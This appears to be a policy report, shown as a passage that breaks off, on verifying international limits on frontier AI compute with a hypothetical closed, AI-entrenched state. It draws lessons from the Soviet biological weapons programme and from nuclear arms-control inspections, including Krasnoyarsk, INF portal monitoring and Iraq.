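# Verifying AI agreements with a closed, AI-entrenched state

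## What would have to be verified, and why is a closed, AI-entrenched state a hard case?

Verification, in arms control, means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Most proposals for international agreements to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rely heavily on verification because the likely parties distrust one another. This section considers a signatory that is a closed, AI-entrenched state. Such a state shuts out foreign observers and a free press, and it uses AI for surveillance, policing and administration, so that revolt, coup or succession is unlikely to open the country up. No existing state fully fits this description. Most of the literature is about the United States and China, so its findings apply to this hypothetical state only by extension.

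A regime like that could be terrible for the people living under it without ending humanity's prospects. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarianism would ruin the whole future only if a regime emerged, dominated all or a substantial part of the world, and entrenched itself indefinitely. A permanent autocracy in one region may never dominate that much of the world. It may still be an existential risk factor, which EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. War between great powers is an example. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that such wars effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*).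 The autocracy would raise the risk if other governments could not check whether it was keeping to a limit on AI, because they would then have to choose between no limit and one that might restrain only themselves. The size of the increase depends on the regime's means, and one with few AI chips and no way to get more would add little.

### Which inputs leave physical traces

AI progress depends mainly on compute, data and algorithms (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), and on the skilled people who combine them. Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Scher identifies these chips and buildings as the only input with a notable physical footprint.

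The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists further reasons to build verification on compute. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make them, and TSMC of Taiwan alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also notes that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips.

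An algorithm, by contrast, may be an idea that fits on a page, and data sits on ordinary disks. People are somewhere in between. They occupy offices, draw salaries, publish, and talk to colleagues abroad, but a government that controls publication and travel can suppress many of those signs. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development.

An agreement would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training it, so counting chips serves as a proxy.

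### A concrete set of limits

The numbers in an agreement matter because a limit that is easy to check at one scale may be practically impossible to check at another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty's limits are the running example from here on.

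The draft limits the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that a developer may use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report its code and data beforehand, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Below 10^22 there is no oversight. A separate cap of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025.

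The draft also limits hardware, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be registered and kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on a task together, or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second. States have 120 days to produce the register and must update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident.

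The limit on cluster size determines how long an unregistered cluster would take to reach the limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it. Sixteen chips then deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which is slow enough that an unregistered cluster of that size would be a poor way to break the ban.

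A state that hides more than 16 chips reaches that point much sooner. The times below use the same assumptions and treat speed as proportional to the number of chips. They are slightly too short, because large clusters lose some efficiency.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easily others could find it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
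| 100 | About 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |

The middle rows are the problem, because a cluster of several hundred or a few thousand chips could break the ban within weeks and no one can guarantee finding it. Even this assessment assumes some help from inside the country. To locate the smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues rely on domestic authorities, who can demand sales records, question technicians and send in the police while international inspectors observe. They concede that this may not be enough if a country deliberately undermines its own search. In a closed, AI-entrenched state, the authorities running the search would answer to the government under suspicion.

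### Dividing the task

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with declarations in which each party reports its large clusters and what it runs on them, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The other parties then need assurance on several separate claims.

Suppose a state declares a data centre of 20,000 H100-equivalents and reports that the chips only run an existing chatbot. Inspectors would have to establish that the chips are running that chatbot and that this use is permitted, since an honest declaration can still describe a violation. They would also have to show that the site has no unreported use. If 5% of its capacity were unaccounted for, that would be 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the banned threshold in about 12 days. All of these checks would achieve little if the state had a second, undeclared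 data centre.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as only about as strong as its weakest part. They add that small violations can accumulate, for instance if the state combines a modest hidden cluster with some unreported time at a declared site.

Overall, they find that with substantial research and development, states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. But they define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so this fairly optimistic finding does not necessarily apply to a threshold of 16 chips.

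Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem differently, into preventing misuse of monitored chips, preventing diversion of new chips, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity fails first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. Monitoring works chip by chip, so a lower threshold does not by itself weaken it, and in the worst case inspectors can have the power to a known building cut. A small hidden facility, however, looks like any of a great many ordinary buildings. If the tracking of new chips works, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Such tracking is far from assured in a state with its own chip industry, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has an emerging domestic supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten also assess only technical feasibility and set aside friction over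 sovereignty, which would be much of the difficulty in a closed state.

Verification also has to cover research, because better methods weaken any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^22, and a hidden cluster could achieve the same result at 1/27 the size. Their draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. The literature uses the term "restricted research" for work that an agreement forbids because it would make AI more capable or efficient, or would weaken verification.

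A covert research project would test its ideas in a secret data centre, and the ideas that worked would reduce the size of the data centre it needed. Scher ranks secret data centres as the most difficult challenge in verifying research limits too.

### Closed, entrenched and AI-enabled

The hypothetical state combines three properties that people often treat as one. A country can have any of them without the others, and each makes a different part of verification harder.

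A closed state gives outsiders little access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or none from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its consent. Chip location tracking and automatic reporting need agreed rules about hardware. A closed government could admit inspectors to its declared sites and remain closed everywhere else, so its closure would most hinder the search for undeclared sites and the checking of research.

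Wasil and colleagues also list whistleblowers among the methods that need no access, which seems optimistic for a closed state. They recognise that a determined state might block its employees from contacting anyone, but the remedy they suggest, regular in-person interviews, requires access. Governments have reasons besides cheating to stay closed. The access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre might reveal sensitive information.

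Entrenchment means that no one expects a change of rulers. This removes the chance that a regime's fall will expose violations inspectors missed, though it doesn't itself hide them. According to 80,000 Hours, past totalitarian regimes fell to some mix of outside competition, internal resistance and failed succession, and advanced AI might counteract all of these. When a regime falls, its archives may open and its officials may talk; Moscow admitted to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Inspectors cannot count on such disclosures from an entrenched state. If they miss a hidden site at the start, the mistake could last as long as the agreement, which Scher and colleagues envisage lasting decades. However, AI chips typically last only a few years in use, so a secret stock loses its value unless the state can replenish it or keeps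 finding more efficient methods. Entrenchment therefore matters most for tracking new chips and enforcing research limits, because small violations there can continue for a very long time.

"AI-enabled" here means that the regime needs fewer people, both to rule and to do research. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, since machines could do work that once required many cooperating humans. The same substitution weakens verification, because three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. In their analysis, how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A project with thirty loyal engineers has far fewer people who might leak than one with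 three thousand.

AI entrenchment weakens the verification of research limits most. For now, most AI research needs both human experts and compute. Scher judged in June 2026 that humans remained important, though he expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. Once AI systems can do the research, only compute is needed, and inspectors learn much less from the interviews and employment records of known experts. Scher thinks inspectors would gain one advantage, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. That helps with declared chips, where inspectors could screen what the models are working on, but they would have to find the building that houses any undeclared chips before they could screen those.

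## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme after signing a ban?

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest precedent for a closed state secretly breaking a ban on a dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built what *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) calls by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind in the world.

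The main history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, some Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents. The Russian military still keeps its files closed. Most of the scientists knew their laboratories well but knew very little about the Kremlin's reasoning, so the evidence is stronger on how the programme worked than on why it began.

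### A treaty without inspections

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

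The resulting Convention took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons, but allows work for protective or peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb, and outsiders can rarely tell which it is doing without going inside.

A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which could investigate. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member and could veto an investigation of itself. Russia later proposed giving the Council a vote on the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged chemical and biological attacks. Other states overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, according to NDU Press (2023).

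Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme to the very end of 1971, when the treaty was almost ready to sign. Zilinskas dates it to between 1969 and 1971, and lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind it. If he is right, the lack of inspections was one reason for the breach.

### Why Moscow broke the ban

In Zilinskas's reconstruction, two men pushed hardest for the new programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed it until 1964. Several former weapons scientists thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. He reportedly said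 that the Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing programme, had colleagues who thought germ weapons pointless beside nuclear ones, and genetic engineering gave him a counterargument.

Both men could point to an American threat that no longer existed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB, the security service, told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, usually claiming that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false. But military intelligence often exaggerated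 American strength to win funding for weapons, and few people lower down could check what they were told.

The United States had also encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They continued after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to report that a covert offensive programme had survived. The National Security Council learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

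It is unclear how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. Both could be true if the deception affected only the scale of the anthrax work. The Central Committee papers Leitenberg obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

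Soviet intelligence never located an American biological weapons site between 1971 and 1992. That does not seem to have reassured anyone, since a government that expects cheating can treat a failed search as proof of good concealment. The lack of inspections therefore hurt the honest party too, because the United States had no agreed way to show that it had ended its programme.

### How Biopreparat stayed hidden

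A top-secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation founded in 1974. It actually answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military body in charge of the weapons programme. Biopreparat managed a project code-named Ferment, which used genetic engineering to create strains that do not exist in nature, such as plague bacteria that resist common antibiotics.

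Estimates of the programme's size depend partly on what they include. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also counts about 50, but notes that some worked only partly on weapons. Staff figures are less certain. The Congressional Research Service refers to thousands of weapons scientists, while one review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book mentions as many as 65,000 employees between 1928 and 1992.

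The Soviet government hid the programme mainly by placing it inside a real industry. Soviet factories used microbes to make pharmaceuticals, dietary supplements and single-cell protein, and Zilinskas explains that this industry was Biopreparat's "legend", or cover story. A tank that grows bacteria for protein looks much like one that grows bacteria for weapons, and satellite images show only the roof above it. Weapons and defensive research also went on side by side, often in the same institutes, so even a visitor who got inside might have seen lawful work on vaccines.

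The military had at least seven or eight plants on standby, so it did not need large stocks of finished agent. Together, the plants could begin producing thousands of tons within a year of an order to prepare for war. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). An idle plant of this kind is hard to tell from a drug factory with spare capacity.

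Within the state, the biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one, because only the biological programme was illegal. Access required a special "F" clearance, and even Biopreparat's managers generally did not know what the leadership had decided or why. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about military strategy. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" never appears in their two volumes of findings. Military officials also habitually lied to the Politburo. Many people a foreign government might have questioned could therefore have denied the programme in good faith.

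### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Compound 19, a military microbiology institute, stood in the south of the city. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and failed to replace it, and that the machinery then ran for several hours.

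The official explanation was contaminated meat. Soviet journals reported in 1980 that livestock south of the city had caught anthrax and that people had fallen ill after eating or handling the animals. Soviet physicians later reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. The story was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution.

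Word of an accident reached the West through émigrés, and a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report that October. As more reports appeared, American analysts re-examined what their national technical means (satellites, signals interception and other ways of watching a state without its help) had collected in the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. Analysts had not recognised the significance of this evidence before the reports appeared.

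US intelligence agencies soon concluded that the institute had accidentally released spores. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of the ban, to review the evidence, and he was not convinced. Much of it was second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. US intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States, and he called the meat explanation completely plausible.

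Anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. The analysts wrongly assumed that inhaled anthrax kills too quickly to explain deaths that continued for nearly two months, so they supposed that some victims must have eaten infected meat.

Meselson was able to investigate on site only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from an official list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, together with gravestones, notes from 42 autopsies, surviving hospital lists and interviews in victims' homes. The team then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979 (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

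Investigators could establish where 66 patients had been, and 60 of them were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five of the 60 patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes inside the strip. Those classes began on Monday 2 April, so the five had probably not breathed in the spores before then. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day, but fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of April showed a wind in that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that Monday. Bad meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

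None of this showed what Compound 19 had been working on. The amount released could help to show that, because a gram could have come from legal vaccine research, while kilograms would suggest production for weapons. Meselson and colleagues estimated the amount from deaths at a ceramics workshop about 2.8 km downwind, where around 2% of the workers had died. On one estimate of human susceptibility, a dose of nine spores would cause that death rate, which implies a release of about 4 billion spores. Assuming that people are less susceptible raises the estimate 150-fold. By weight, the estimates range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

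The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, and Wampler and Blanton report that American weapons experts "hooted" at the new figure. The epidemiology is much better evidence of the spores' source than of their quantity. The stronger evidence of the institute's purpose is the testimony of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

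After the accident, Moscow moved production to Stepnogorsk. Western governments had correctly accused the Soviet Union of breaching the ban, but the programme continued for more than a decade afterwards.

### How the secret came out

The programme's first defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989, in late October according to Leitenberg or in March according to Zilinskas. In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Their leaders and senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times over the following sixteen months.

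Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. The Politburo had discussed it since November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems", and the proposal at that time was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. Gorbachev made large concessions on nuclear and conventional arms in the same years, so openness about one kind of weapon was a poor guide to honesty about another.

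Moscow allowed American and British experts to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive and limited what the visitors could see, but the visitors left believing it was offensive. That December, Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, joined a Soviet team on a return visit to American sites. By his own account, he came home persuaded that the United States had no offensive programme. He defected in 1992. His disclosures showed that the Reagan administration's accusations, which many scientists had thought exaggerated, had understated the problem.

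Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were true, and in May he said in an interview that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the outbreak. Pasechnik had defected while the Soviet regime was in power, but Alibek defected and Yeltsin made his admission only after it had fallen.

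### Inspections that Russia agreed to and then blocked

Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme but left the officers who had run it in their posts. By September 1992, after more defections, the US and British governments had concluded that the work was continuing. They pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to give them access to the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Talks on how to do this ran from 1993 to 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for wrecking them, and Yeltsin for losing interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. The ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote twenty years later.

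The civilian sites opened up largely because American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry plants to other work. The access that came with the funds gave outsiders assurance that these plants had changed. Russia's military would not make the same bargain, even though the country was desperately short of cash in the 1990s.

Members of the Convention also tried to add the verification that the 1972 text had left out. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Here the transparency-security trade-off led an open country to turn down inspections. The Convention still has no verification mechanism, a gap that the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing,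 and the BWC is Falling Behind* criticises. Members are supposed to exchange annual reports as a confidence-building measure. The Council, a Moscow think tank with an interest in highlighting Western lapses, says five of NATO's 32 members did not submit one in 2026.

Russia has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission, and its official position is that the Soviet Union only did defensive research. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) finds instead that Russia is violating the Convention with an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The department had already said in 2021 that Russia maintained such a programme. Without access to the military laboratories, other countries have to take the department's conclusion largely on trust.

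A similar difficulty arose in October 2026, when the United States formally asked Moscow for information about a plague scare (Knox, 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). A worker from a plague research centre in Siberia had died. Russia had disclosed little about the case, according to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The death may have nothing to do with weapons, but other governments have few ways to find out.

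### How much of this applies to AI

The Soviet method of concealment would suit a covert AI project well. A country with a large civilian AI industry already has data centres, chip orders and engineers, and could hide a secret project among them much as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat among fermentation plants. The same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a banned model. Splitting the work among many modest sites, each with an innocent purpose, would also help conceal it.

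The Convention never banned research, so a state could lawfully do much of the early work towards a weapon. An AI agreement that left research alone would have the same gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty tries to close it, but a ban would not make the research easier to detect. Apart from the chips needed to test the results, work on better training methods needs even less distinctive equipment than work on plague bacteria.

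Much of what the Convention bans depends on purpose, so Moscow could answer almost any discovery by saying the work was for vaccines. As late as 1998, a Russian general was saying that Compound 19 had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for vaccine tests. A limit on training compute avoids this problem because it depends on quantity. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and inspectors find a training run of 10^25, the run breaks the limit whatever its purpose.

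AI and biological weapons also need very different physical inputs. A microbiologist can grow a production batch from a single vial, and on the lowest estimate a few milligrams of spores were enough to kill more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and large clusters of them need a great deal of electricity. This makes a big covert project harder to hide in AI than in biology, though the difference shrinks as the limit falls towards a few hundred chips. AI may be easier to hide in one respect, because a secret training run need not cause anything as noticeable as the accidental release that killed people downwind and exposed the Soviet programme.

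The case is also poor evidence about whether inspections work, because the Convention never provided for any. It does show the danger of signing an agreement before settling the terms of access. Russia, under heavy pressure and short of money, signed a promise to open its military laboratories, then argued about the terms for three years until the other side gave up. A closed state could do the same with its data centres if an AI agreement left the details of inspection to further talks. The other parties would be safer if the first visits took place before their own limits came into force.

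## When has verification worked against closed states?

Nuclear arms control offers better evidence about inspections, because governments have tried almost every degree of access, from none to foreign officers living beside a missile factory. The Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea were all closed when they first accepted limits. Other governments detected some of their violations and missed others.

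### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers abroad could record an underground test, but seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the doubtful sites.

The United States had once insisted on twelve to twenty inspection visits a year, but by late 1962 it was asking for eight to ten, according to President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, noting that the request was now seven and the Soviet offer was three (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). Khrushchev thought inspection unnecessary and had told Kennedy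 that he was offering it only to get an agreement.

The two sides also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. Moscow feared that inspectors would spy on the way to a site, and it wanted to confine them to earthquake zones. Kennedy was willing to accept precautions on the journey, but he pointed out that a tremor outside those zones would be especially suspicious. Moscow wanted to fix the number of visits first and settle the procedures later. The Western governments wanted to settle the procedures first, which looks wise given that Russia promised biological inspections in 1992 and never fully allowed them.

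*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings. The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could check for from outside each other's territory. It allowed underground tests, so it didn't need on-site inspections (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

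Better instruments have since made closed states easier to monitor. A global network of about 300 sensors now monitors for nuclear explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). North Korea is one of the most closed countries in the world, but the shock waves from its tests travel beyond its borders, where its government can't prevent others from measuring them.

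### Counting missiles from orbit

The Soviet Union also refused inspections under SALT I, the first strategic arms agreements, which it signed with the United States in 1972. Each country instead relied on its own satellites and other national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The concealment ban exempted existing construction practices, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*.

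American confidence came from a decade of satellite photographs. CORONA satellites covered huge areas at low resolution, and GAMBIT satellites photographed a few targets in detail. By 1968 analysts were willing to report that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because they believed CORONA would have revealed any. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* adds that the officials who ran these systems were more cautious, and worried that negotiators expected too much of the satellites.

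Counting weapons worked better than judging their quality. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) concluded that the United States could monitor most numerical limits in the next proposed treaty, SALT II, with high or fairly high confidence, so long as Soviet practices did not change. Limits on what the weapons could do were much harder to monitor. Soviet engineers had already got around a safeguard that Washington thought it had secured. They fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos built for the SS-11, which an accurate count of silos would not have prevented.

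A cap on training compute is also numerical, but no satellite can count arithmetic operations.

### Six years of denial at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of the 1972 package, required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

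The Soviet radar building rose ten storeys above its surroundings, but construction had gone on for several years before anyone in Washington knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Once CIA analysts had images of the site, they could compare the antenna's tilt with that of similar Soviet radars.

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But Soviet officials acknowledged in an internal reference note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the antenna faced inland and that this contradicted the treaty. The government let three members of Congress tour the secret site in September 1987 (Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*). In July 1988 it still denied any violation but offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the treaty for another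 nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

In October 1989, more than six years after satellites first photographed the radar, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that it was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Satellites had detected the radar before it could operate, but the Soviet leadership admitted the violation only when it had its own reasons to do so.

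### Americans at the gates of a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much more intrusive. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. International Information Programs, a US government information service, counted 1,846 Soviet missiles among these.

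The United States and the Soviet Union each declared what weapons they had and where, and then inspected the other's sites. In 60 days in the summer of 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there. After that first round, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, falling to 15 after three years and to 10 for the last five (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). That allowed each side at most 185 short-notice visits over thirteen years, in addition to visits to watch missiles being destroyed.

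The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20. The factory still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that had a very similar first stage and left the plant in a similar canister on a similar railcar. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage inside, which was 2.87 metres in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25.

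Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night, while a Soviet team did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans could not enter the factory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and used an imaging machine to check the length of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. The United States could check for banned missiles without learning the Soviet Union's manufacturing secrets, because a missile is too big to leave the plant except through a few guarded gates.

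These teams visited only declared sites, and satellites and spies had to find any others. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that the treaty banned, about five years after development had begun. Baker still tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. That reasoning is sound for missiles, since a small force may change little, but it would be less reassuring for AI if one hidden training run could do the damage.

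### Iraq and North Korea

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks this mainly by keeping accounts of nuclear material. Operators declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb. It puts that amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though critics think a bomb needs much less.

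As far as Baker could establish, no state has ever tried to divert that much from a plant under full safeguards. States that cheated have done so outside such plants. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings, which they had no routine right to enter. Iraqi engineers were enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

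Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in early 1991 exposed its nuclear programme. The UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than usual, and that June a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. It had also planned to take safeguarded uranium, but dropped the plan after coalition bombing destroyed equipment it needed.

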